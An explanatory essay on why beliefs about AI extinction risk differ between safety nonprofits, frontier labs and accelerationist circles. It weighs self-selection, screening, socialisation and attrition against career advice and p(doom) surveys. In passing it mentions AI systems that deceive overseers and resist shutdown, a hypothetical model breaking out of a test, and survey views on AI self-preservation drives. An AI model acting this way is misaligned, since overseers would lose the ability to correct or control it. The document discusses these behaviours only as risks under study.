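# Do People Join AI Safety Organisations, Frontier Labs and Accelerationist Circles Because of What They Already Believe About AI Risk?

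## The three groups and the ways their members could come to think alike

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models, and warned that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who stayed publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). All three had chosen to work for a company developing a technology they considered dangerous.

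Some people work at frontier AI labs. Others with much the same training work at nonprofits that exist to reduce the danger from AI, and others regard that danger as negligible and campaign for faster development. Members of each group may think alike because their workplace shaped their opinions. They may also have sorted themselves by opinion before they arrived, employers may have picked those who already agreed with them, or the people who disagreed may have left. Which explanation is right matters to anyone deciding how much weight to give these opinions. VandeHei and Allen argue that it would be reckless to ignore the staff of AI companies, because they see models that the public has not yet seen. This argument is good if the unreleased models are what worried the staff, but weaker if they were already worried when they joined.

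### Who the groups are

A safety organisation is a nonprofit, institute or similar body whose main purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is one of the oldest. METR, another nonprofit, tests what advanced models can do. People join by taking a job or through a fellowship, typically a few months of research under an established supervisor. Fellowships make it harder to tell whether people held their beliefs before joining, because fellows can spend those months among people who worry about AI and may be persuaded by them before being offered a permanent post.

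A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Joining one means passing interviews and taking a salaried job, often with shares in the company, so people have many reasons to join that have nothing to do with AI risk. Some staff do capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, and others try to make the models safer. An average over "frontier lab employees" therefore combines people who may have joined for opposite reasons. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had spent three years working on how to train models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, one of the two who answered him, leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. People can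 also fear AI and still work at a lab. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks and racing anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

Accelerationists hold that AI development should go faster and that most efforts to slow it do harm. The best-known circle is e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", an online movement that began in 2022. Joining requires no more than adding "e/acc" to a social media profile, as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan did to endorse the movement. Because the movement is named after the belief, its members favour acceleration almost by definition. It remains unclear whether they favoured faster development before they met the movement or picked up the view along with the label.

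The groups overlap, and people move between them. An engineer at a frontier lab can also be labelled e/acc. Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed research at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Many early recruits to AI safety came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good (and whose name e/acc plays on). The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 until it closed in 2024, shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Someone might encounter the case for AI risk in that setting, come to believe it over several years and then take a safety job. A survey of new hires would correctly show that this person held the belief before joining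 the employer, but not whether friends in the movement had persuaded them.

### What p(doom) measures

People in these circles often state their worry as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios lists several ways this could happen, including people using AI to design biological weapons, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves itself faster than humans can follow. The figures people quote also refer to different outcomes and timeframes. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, has given 10% to 20% for extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put 25% on things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Comparing p(doom) between two workplaces is useful only if people at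 both answered the same question.

Inside a lab, Axios explains, a 10% risk can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas few passengers would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. New employees may pick up this usage from their colleagues. Someone who never put a figure on a vague unease may soon say "ten per cent" without having become more worried, and survey researchers could easily mistake that for a change of mind.

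### Four processes and a common cause

Self-selection means people choose a workplace or community partly because of beliefs they held before joining. For example, a student who thinks AI could end civilisation might apply to a safety nonprofit that a student who finds the idea silly would not consider.

Screening occurs when an organisation admits people partly according to their beliefs or motives. It can be deliberate, as when an interviewer checks for mission alignment, meaning that a candidate's motives agree with the employer's stated purpose. It can also happen without anyone asking about beliefs. Employers who keep recruiting from the same universities with the same tests narrow the range of people they admit, as Bretz, Ash and Dreher pointed out in *Do People Make the Place?* (1988). A safety organisation that hired mostly through effective altruist contacts would probably narrow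 its range of opinion in the same way.

Socialisation is change in a person's beliefs after joining, whether colleagues, incentives or the work itself cause it. It includes learning as well as conformity. An engineer might become frightened after watching an unreleased model break out of a test, which outsiders would want to know about. Another might stop worrying because the value of her shares depends on the next model, and that is a worse reason to change her mind. Both count as socialisation, so showing that it happened does not establish whether the new belief deserves trust.

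Attrition is the departure of members. If leavers differ from stayers, the group's average belief shifts even though nobody has changed their mind.

Much of this scheme comes from organisational psychology, where Benjamin Schneider set out the attraction-selection-attrition model in "The People Make the Place" (1987). Schneider argued that "the attributes of people", rather than technology, structure or the outside environment, as earlier theories held, "are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung, *The People Make the Place Complicated*, 2008). In his model, an organisation attracts people who resemble its members, selects similar applicants, and loses those who don't fit. The model predicts that the staff will grow more alike over time, which psychologists call the homogeneity hypothesis. Schneider and his co-authors expected this to do harm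 because a like-minded workforce becomes ingrown and resists change, as Billsberry summarises the argument in *ASA Theory* (2004).

Schneider's "attraction" is self-selection, and his "selection" is screening. The three-part name leaves out socialisation, but Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, had earlier described a cycle that included it and would bring to the top the people whose motives best suited each setting.

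The model needs some adapting to fit opinions about AI. Schneider mostly had personality and interests in mind. Unlike a temperament, a forecast of extinction can be right or wrong, and people may converge on it because they are responding to the same evidence. The homogeneity hypothesis also concerns how much members differ from one another, while the puzzle about AI workplaces is mostly about averages. A lab where everyone puts the risk of extinction at 10% is as homogeneous as one where everyone puts it at 1%. Denton made a related point in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (1999), that the effect of a uniform workforce on an organisation depends on the level around which it is uniform.

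Belief may also play no part in the choice of job. Thinking about AI for a long time may make people both more worried about it and more likely to work on it, simply because they know the subject and find it absorbing. If long thought is a common cause in this way, they would have taken the same job even without the worry, whereas under self-selection they would have worked somewhere else.

Both explanations predict that recruits are already worried about AI risk when they start, which makes them hard to separate. Researchers could compare joiners with people who have thought about AI for just as long but work on something else. If both groups are equally worried, long acquaintance with the subject is a plausible explanation. The comparison would be biased, though, if people who find the arguments for AI risk unconvincing tend to stop reading them.

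Long-time readers would then already be selected, so matching people on years of reading would hide some of the selection the comparison was meant to detect.

### What each process would leave in the data

| Process | Gap it predicts | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | A belief gap on the first day, already present between applicants and similar people who did not apply | Beliefs of applicants and of people seeking similar work elsewhere |
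| Screening | A gap between applicants and hires | Beliefs of all applicants, from before the hiring decision |
| Socialisation | Change with years of service | Repeated answers from the same employees, and from outsiders over the same years |
| Attrition | A gap between leavers and stayers | Beliefs of all staff, from before anyone left |
| Common cause | A first-day gap that shrinks among people who have thought about AI equally long | Time that joiners and non-joiners have spent on the subject |

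The four processes can all operate at once, and their effects add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average p(doom) is 5% among AI researchers who never apply to a certain lab, 11% among applicants, and 14% among hires on their first day. Some hires later leave. Those who stay had averaged 15% on their first day, and today they average 20%. If the outsiders have stayed at 5%, the present gap is 15 points, and it splits as follows:

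20 − 5 = (11 − 5) + (14 − 11) + (15 − 14) + (20 − 15)

Self-selection accounts for 6 points, screening for 3, attrition for 1 and socialisation for 5. A single survey of staff and outsiders would show only the 20 and the 5, which many other splits would fit equally well. Denton acknowledges a similar problem in his own study, where a sample of current employees could not separate the effects of attraction, selection and attrition.

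Real cases would be harder to divide up this way. A candidate who turns down an offer is self-selecting, but the calculation counts the effect as screening. The 5 points attributed to socialisation come only from people who stayed. If the job made half the recruits more worried and half less, and the second half quit, the stayers' answers would suggest that the job makes people more worried, even though its average effect was zero. Outsiders' views also change, since they too watch the models improve, so any change they share with the staff must be subtracted before the rest is attributed to the workplace.

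Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic researcher who answered Coxon, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Every explanation in the table could account for that pattern. The earliest recruits may have been the most worried on arrival, and may be senior now because they came first. Managers may promote people who share their concern, which is a form of screening after hiring. Senior staff may have learned more about what unreleased models do. Unworried colleagues may have left before reaching the upper ranks. The people who have studied AI longest may also be both the most expert and the most afraid. Rank is also an unreliable measure of length of service, as Denton notes in criticising an earlier test of Schneider's model.

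In 1982, Schneider called for studies that follow people over time, in many workplaces, and measure the people themselves. Such studies could separate these explanations. He argued that research inside one organisation has self-selection built into it and often leaves too little variation to work with. If nearly everyone at a safety nonprofit puts p(doom) above 20%, a survey of its staff cannot show how much that belief affects who joins.

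A test of self-selection also needs people who could have applied but did not. Billsberry compared applicants to British utility companies with people seeking similar work at the same time, because otherwise a preference for a type of work can be mistaken for a preference for a particular employer. An equivalent AI study would compare applicants to Anthropic with machine-learning engineers applying for similar jobs at companies with no stake in the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction.

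Ideally, a survey would ask every applicant for their p(doom) before the hiring decision, then ask recruits again on their first day, every year afterwards and when they leave, always in the same words. The answers would have to be confidential, because public statements may err in either direction. VandeHei and Allen report critics' charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations, but also Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears for the press. Labs and nonprofits could run such a survey. Accelerationist circles have no application forms or leaving dates, so the nearest substitute is what people wrote about AI before they adopted the label.

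## How a belief about AI risk changes which job looks right

Self-selection can happen only if a belief about AI risk changes which job a person prefers, and often the belief won't. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can still take the best-paid engineering job they can get, much as people who worry about the climate work for airlines. The belief's influence depends on what else the person wants from work and how they think their own work would affect the risk.

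### A simple model of job choice

Suppose a person scores each job like this:

value of a job = pay and interest + m × good done

"Pay and interest" covers everything the person wants for themselves, from salary to absorbing problems. "Good done" is the good they believe the job does for the world, and it is negative if they think the job does harm. The number m is the weight they give to that good compared with their own rewards. In this model, a belief about AI risk matters only through "good done". A person whose m is zero takes the same job whatever their p(doom). If m is small, their p(doom) affects their choice only when two jobs are about equal in pay and interest.

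Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, worked out what happens in a labour market where some workers have a positive m. They had in mind schools, charities and public services, whose staff often care whether the work succeeds. In their model a project succeeds with a probability equal to the worker's effort, e, and effort costs the worker e²/2. The employer can't contract on effort, so it pays a bonus, b, when the project succeeds. A motivated worker also gets a satisfaction worth θ from success, and θ is larger if the employer pursues the mission the worker prefers. The worker does best by choosing

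e = b + θ

which means that a unit of motivation produces as much effort as a unit of bonus. If success is worth π to the employer, its expected gain is (π − b)(b + θ), less a small fixed wage. When the worker has no attractive alternative and cares less about success than the employer does, that gain is largest at

b = (π − θ)/2

In an invented example with π = 0.6, a worker who shares the mission (θ = 0.3) gets a bonus of 0.15 and succeeds 45% of the time, while a worker who would prefer a different mission (θ = 0.1) gets 0.25 and succeeds 35% of the time. The better-matched worker costs less and is more productive. That worker is also happier, because satisfaction from the mission more than makes up for the smaller bonus.

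If two employers have each hired the worker who prefers the other's mission, both employers and both workers would gain from a swap. Besley and Ghatak prove that an arrangement is stable only if it pairs employers with workers who share their mission. When profit-seeking firms compete hard for the same people, mission-driven employers have to raise their bonuses, but they can still pay exactly θ less than those firms.

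Applied to AI, the model predicts that people who care about safety will work at organisations devoted to it and accept weaker financial incentives there. These incentives are bonuses, since every worker in the model gets the same fixed wage. Low salaries at a nonprofit therefore don't confirm the prediction by themselves. Such sorting can also matter at profit-making firms, and Besley and Ghatak give the example of the Body Shop, a cosmetics company with declared ethical values. A frontier lab could likewise recruit on its mission and pay very well.

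The model also takes each worker's motivation as given, so it accounts for selection but not socialisation. Its parameter θ represents a taste, like a teacher's preference for one curriculum over another, whereas the satisfaction of working on AI safety depends partly on a factual belief. Two people who both want humanity to survive can prefer different employers because they disagree about how a lab affects humanity's chances.

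### Why p(doom) does not settle the destination

A person's p(doom) limits how much good they can expect safety work to do. Someone who puts it at 1% must think that all the safety work in the world could remove at most one percentage point of risk. At 20% there is more to gain, but the estimate doesn't show whether any particular job lowers the risk, raises it or makes no difference. To choose a job, the person also needs a view on how powerful AI will become and how soon, and on whether taking part in building it helps.

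Expectations about how powerful AI will become, and how soon, can change which job someone chooses even if their p(doom) stays the same. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because AI had progressed faster that year than its job board manager expected. 80,000 Hours reasoned that AI able to transform the world might well arrive within five years, and that making the change go well was now the most important thing anyone could do for human health or for animals. It also says that jobs in other fields would matter relatively more if AI progress levelled off, so people who expect a plateau would have no reason to follow its advice.

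People who expect powerful AI soon can still disagree about which side of the industry to work on. For example, three engineers might all expect machines to outperform people at nearly everything within ten years. Asha puts p(doom) at 20% and thinks a careful company in the lead would lower it by setting standards that others copy. Ben also puts it at 20%, but he thinks the danger comes from speed, so every strong engineer who joins a lab shortens the time left to prepare. Clara puts it at 1%, and she thinks powerful AI will cure diseases, so each year of delay means more deaths.

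Suppose all three give the lab job 10 points and the nonprofit job 4 for pay and interest, and m is 2 for each of them. These numbers, like the others, are invented.

| Engineer | p(doom) | Good done at the lab | Good done at the nonprofit | Value of the lab job | Value of the nonprofit job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 20% | +3 | +1 | 16 | 6 |
| Ben | 20% | −2 | +3 | 6 | 10 |
| Clara | 1% | +2 | −1 | 14 | 2 |

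Asha and Clara join the lab, Asha to make it safer and Clara to speed it up, and Ben joins the nonprofit. Average p(doom) is then 10.5% at the lab and 20% at the nonprofit. This gap of 9.5 percentage points existed before anyone started work, and it comes entirely from Clara, whose p(doom) is 1%. Asha and Ben are both at 20%, so p(doom) doesn't explain why they chose different employers.

The scores also show whose job choice is evidence of what they believe. If m were zero, all three would take the lab job, because it pays better. Ben's move to the nonprofit is therefore good evidence that he cares about the mission and thinks the nonprofit does more good. Asha's move to the lab is weak evidence of either, since she would have gone there for the money anyway. If Ben's m were 1 instead of 2, he would join the lab too, even though he believed his work there did harm. So selection on belief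 should be stronger at a low-paying nonprofit than at a lab, provided the people at the nonprofit could have had the lab job.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is the best-known attempt to weigh these considerations for job-seekers. It addresses people who already want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". Some jobs at these companies may be among the best available for reducing the risk, but others may be extremely harmful.

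80,000 Hours favours jobs in technical safety research, governance, writing and carrying out company safety policies, and information security, such as preventing model theft. Staff in these jobs can use stronger models and more computing power than people outside the company, and they work beside the people whose systems they are trying to make safe. 80,000 Hours thinks this work can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall.

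80,000 Hours objects to most other jobs at a lab, including those in sales, fundraising and human resources, mainly because they help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer, leaving everyone less time to prepare. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to welcome its success. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in go-to-market roles, which are jobs that bring products to customers.

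80,000 Hours describes several complications with the acceleration objection. Safety research can speed up AI progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, made models easier to control and also far more useful, which attracted more investment. Delay may also be harmful. If researchers pause while computer chips keep accumulating, progress could be more sudden when it resumes, and people would have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still harmless. And a careful company that moves fast might keep careless ones out of the lead, as Asha believes.

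People who want a lab job often argue that somebody else would do the work if they turned it down. 80,000 Hours replies that a job offer is evidence that the applicant is better than the next candidate, so accepting it would speed up a harmful project. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case an extra applicant adds to the total work done. 80,000 Hours adds that common-sense morality counsels against doing harm even when the harm would happen anyway. An applicant who discounts the harm of a capabilities job because someone else would have done it should in fairness also discount the good of a safety job, since someone else would probably have done much of that too.

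One of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted anonymously made a more careful form of the argument. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds roughly 1/6,000 to the research effort, while what that person learns might later contribute much more to safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions. The estimate also holds only if researchers contribute equally, and someone good enough for a frontier lab to hire probably contributes more than average.

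80,000 Hours expects socialisation too. Some of the people it spoke to warned against lab jobs because colleagues can change a person's mind without a good argument. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, but that a recruit who finds the company too relaxed about risk may gradually become more relaxed as well. Shares that reward long service can have a similar effect by making it hard to leave. It recommends keeping friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, and enough savings to quit. It also warns applicants that the staff they meet will be mostly honest but "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". That claim covers self-selection, screening and attrition, and 80,000 Hours offers it as a judgement, without data.

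In the first version of its advice, from June 2023, 80,000 Hours called broad capabilities work "probably harmful" but thought that many such jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should be open to capabilities work, and the 11 who replied disagreed with one another. The last substantial update, in August 2024, added doubts about OpenAI after several senior safety staff resigned that spring, complaining of a lack of support.

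The later advice is similar. The 80,000 Hours job board lists 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in each case "AI safety, policy & security roles only". *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page from 80,000 Hours for lab staff, tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who pressed the company over its political activities, and two former colleagues who left for a government institute and a forecasting nonprofit. For people already at a lab, the advice is now about how to use their position, which can include leaving.

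In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd traced much of the disagreement about lab jobs to p(doom), the probability people assign to an AI catastrophe. He said that people who think catastrophe very likely see an indefinite pause as the only option, while those who expect humanity to get through are keener on working at labs.

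That seems to contradict the case of Asha and Ben, but the groups Todd describes differ in more than p(doom). His pessimists also think that alignment research has no real hope of working, and his optimists think that nobody can stop the technology. Those beliefs explain much of why different jobs look right to each group. People with a very high p(doom) often also think alignment research won't work, which may be why p(doom) alone appears to determine their choice.

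Todd wants some people to build support for an international pause and others to prepare for a world without one. He thinks most people should avoid working at companies whose mission they reject, because people in that position tend to last only a couple of years, and he mentions the safety-minded staff who left OpenAI. If he is right, the people who leave labs are mainly those whose beliefs fit worst there.

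### The case for staying away

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the question of whether to work at a frontier lab with "always 'No.'" It argues that labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines and that no lab is on track to make such machines safe, so joining one is, by strong default, among the gravest mistakes a person can make. The essay applies this to safety researchers too, because it says much of what they discover improves the next product and their presence helps the company excuse further scaling. It recommends policy groups and independent research nonprofits instead.

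The conclusion needs several premises, including that nobody yet has an adequate plan for making superhuman AI safe. Joe Carlsmith, who spent years studying AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, accepts that premise and still took a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that no company, including Anthropic, has such a plan, and he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. His disagreement with the conclusion must therefore be about another premise.

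Another premise is that safety staff can't do enough good inside a lab to outweigh the harm. The evidence is mixed. The essay itself credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, and Todd points out that a safety technique does little until someone builds it into the product, which usually takes an insider. But many who tried to steer OpenAI from within have left.

The most important premise is that governments might halt the race. The essay cites public support for regulation and policymakers' private concern, and says that a crisis could bring rapid change. If a halt is achievable, an able person who spends five years at a lab gives up a chance to help bring it about, but if it isn't, staying away does little more than slow the race slightly. Todd thinks a pause is very unlikely in the short term but much more plausible within a few years, once people are more frightened,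 a view that could support either joining a lab or staying away.

Some people refuse lab work on the simpler ground that it is never acceptable to speed up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. This moral rule doesn't depend on how much difference one engineer makes, so it still applies if someone else would take the job. Besley and Ghatak note that workers may care about their personal part in producing a good, as well as about how much of it exists. People can likewise care about having no part in a harm.

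### The case for going in

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended the opposite view in July 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He disagrees with the many critics who think every AI company would like to slow down but fears falling behind. In his view, too many of the competitors don't want to slow down and don't believe in the danger. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries kept away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, and the others would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress, all else equal, but thinks the overall result would be worse.

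He adds that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive company. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and report on what the most advanced models do.

Karnofsky's argument depends on how many worried people there are and where they work. *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, current staff at DeepMind and OpenAI also spoke publicly about the danger. Worried people therefore work at several competing labs, which makes it a little more plausible that if one lab showed restraint, people at others would support it. But only a handful of people chose to speak, so their statements can't show how common the worry is or whether the executives who set the pace share it.

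*Several promising software engineers have asked me* points out that safety-conscious people founded most of the labs. Seven OpenAI staff left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly over differences about safety, as 80,000 Hours notes. A new careful company may improve the industry's habits, but it also adds a competitor, and the argument "better us than them" can then be used to justify founding yet another.

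Individual applicants often use a smaller version of the argument, that a safety-minded person should take the job because otherwise someone less careful will. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* breaks this into three assumptions: that the applicant won't be better than the alternative hire at making AI more powerful, that the applicant will make it safer, and that policy offers no better way to help. The first two are in tension, because the applicant has to be ordinary at the work the lab pays for and unusually effective at something it may value less. They are easier to reconcile for a safety researcher, who does little capabilities work, than for someone who trains models all day and hopes to be a good influence on colleagues.

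Carlsmith's argument assumes less than either version. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm but isn't sure, and says his choice to work there depends instead on whether his own work would help. On this view, a person could be right to work at a harmful company. But he recognises that people who join an institution should by default expect to strengthen whatever it already does, so they need a specific reason to think their own job is an exception.

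### Reasons and rationalisations

People could make any of these arguments to justify a job they already want. Todd said that people should question their motives when they conclude that the most helpful thing they can do is work at a famous, fast-growing, high-paying company. One reader of Carlsmith's post accused him of "tying himself in knots to justify taking the job". Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. Both comments fit what he wrote, because someone who is rationalising can list the same considerations as someone who is reasoning sincerely.

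How people act on an argument is more informative than how they word it. Someone who sincerely thinks a careful company must lead should be choosy about which company, and should be able to name conduct that would change their mind. Someone who is going in to learn should have some idea of when to leave. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Todd includes a practical version of this test, which is to write down in advance what would make you reconsider and give it to friends who will hold you to it. Carlsmith said he would keep his finances such that he could comfortably leave, and he stated where he differs from the company, which counts somewhat in his favour. There is more reason for caution with Karnofsky, because his wife is Anthropic's president and her holding gives him a large stake in its success. He and 80,000 Hours disclose this conflict. It doesn't make his argument wrong,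 but it is a reason to check the premises instead of relying on his judgement.

80,000 Hours' largest funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded. Most of its readers had also already settled on AI as a subject. About 88% of job board users had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs since 80,000 Hours turned towards AI in 2025. Advice that reaches people who already agree with it can influence which employers they choose without much changing how worried they are.

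People who stay away from labs may rationalise too. Refusing a lab job earns respect in circles that regard labs as reckless, and avoiding labs on principle is easy for someone no lab would hire. An accelerationist who owns shares in AI companies also has a reason to find the case for speed convincing. The suspicion is strongest for well-paid lab jobs only because the belief and the money both favour taking the job, as they did for Asha.

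Rationalisation also makes prior beliefs harder to measure, because a person can change their mind about AI before starting the job. Suppose Asha had no opinion about careful companies until a recruiter called, and then found the case for them persuasive. Even a survey taken when she applied would record her new view as a prior belief. Only something she wrote or said before she wanted the job could show whether she already held that view.

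## Surveys that compare beliefs across workplaces

Surveys of AI researchers are usually done once, after people have chosen where to work. The results can show whether and how much beliefs differ between workplaces, but not what anyone believed on their first day. It makes sense to check whether these differences exist before asking what causes them.

Many comparisons start from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that AI researchers know the technology well enough to make educated guesses about its future. The survey questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human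 species". The median answer was 5%, and a minority with much higher figures pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The answers are now three years old, so they are more useful as a historical baseline than as a measure of current opinion.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from people who came to an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean was 50.5% and their median lay in the 40–60% band, roughly ten times the AI researchers' median. Some of the gap may come from the question, which added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered bands to tick instead of a blank to fill in, or from the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. But much of it probably comes from who chose to attend. People aren't paid to go to a public event, so they go mainly because the subject matters to them, and those who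 dismiss AI risk stay away. Since an audience can differ this much from AI researchers before an event starts, a large gap between two workplaces isn't by itself evidence that either one changed anyone's mind.

### The guests at a summit on existential risk

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In February 2026, the organisers asked people due to attend how likely they thought human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the lowest and highest were 5% and 95%.

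The median is five times what AI researchers gave in 2023, but the two questions differ in one way that would raise the summit figure and another that would lower it. The summit question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might end humanity or permanently take away its control. One respondent said most of their probability came from indirect routes, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. However, the summit question stopped at 2100, while the 2023 question had no end date.

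When the organisers published the results, a critic objected that they had chosen guests partly for their beliefs. The critic said most guests came from one cluster of opinion, close to effective altruism, that accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had then recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled the guests, and presented the results as what leaders in the field agreed on.

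One of the organisers replied that this kind of selection was fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter thought the reply missed the point, because several groups worry about existential risk but disagree with the cluster. The commenter's examples included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and people around Anthropic who are more favourable to racing ahead. An attendee estimated that about half of the groups the commenter listed had decent representation. The organiser also said that guests' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

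The critic was alleging screening through the invitations, followed by quick socialisation through the memos. The disputed memos argued for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, so the socialisation charge bears mainly on the finding that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that work. The memos were less likely to change anyone's estimate of extinction risk. The invitations could have moved the average estimate in either direction, since inviting more pause campaigners would probably have raised it and inviting more academics would probably have lowered it.

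Most of the selection probably happened long before anyone drew up a guest list. The organisers warned that their respondents were likely to be people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. A 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk had the same drawback, since all of them had already chosen the field.

Beliefs other than p(doom) may account for some of this selection. The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. One commenter noted that people who expect AGI to take much longer have less reason to make a career of AI safety, and that people who care mostly about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and go to other events.

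Among the guests, those who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). It may well be stronger among AI researchers in general. If most people who expect AGI late never enter the field, a survey of people in the field covers only a narrow range of early dates, which would weaken the correlation.

### Safety researchers, academics and industry staff

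Comparing workplaces properly requires asking people in each of them the same questions. Field (2025) did this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study and in which Field was taking part.

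Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For this survey, AGI meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The average ratings for six of the statements were as follows.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
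| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers disagreed sharply with academics and industry staff about whether the risks are overstated, whether an off switch is enough, and whether current methods can lead to AGI. The groups differed much less about whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, which all three tended to believe. So they seem to disagree mainly about how soon such systems will exist and whether people could still control them.

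Field's percentages and averages imply that only seven or eight safety researchers and about 14 industry staff answered. Given how widely the answers varied, chance differences in who answered would typically produce a gap of about half a point between groups this small. Safety researchers and industry staff differed by two points on whether the risks are overstated, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.3-point gap between academics and industry staff easily could be due to chance.

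Even so, a handful of people, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent safety organisations in general. The "industry" label covers engineers at any company that uses machine learning, so the industry column can't show whether staff at Anthropic or OpenAI think more like the safety researchers or more like everyone else.

Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop drives for self-preservation, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers were more likely to belong to the second cluster.

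The respondents who worried least also knew least about the ideas behind the worry. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Of those who were very familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

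Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only modestly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. And a few safety researchers, who are very worried and know the vocabulary from their work, could account for part of the correlation.

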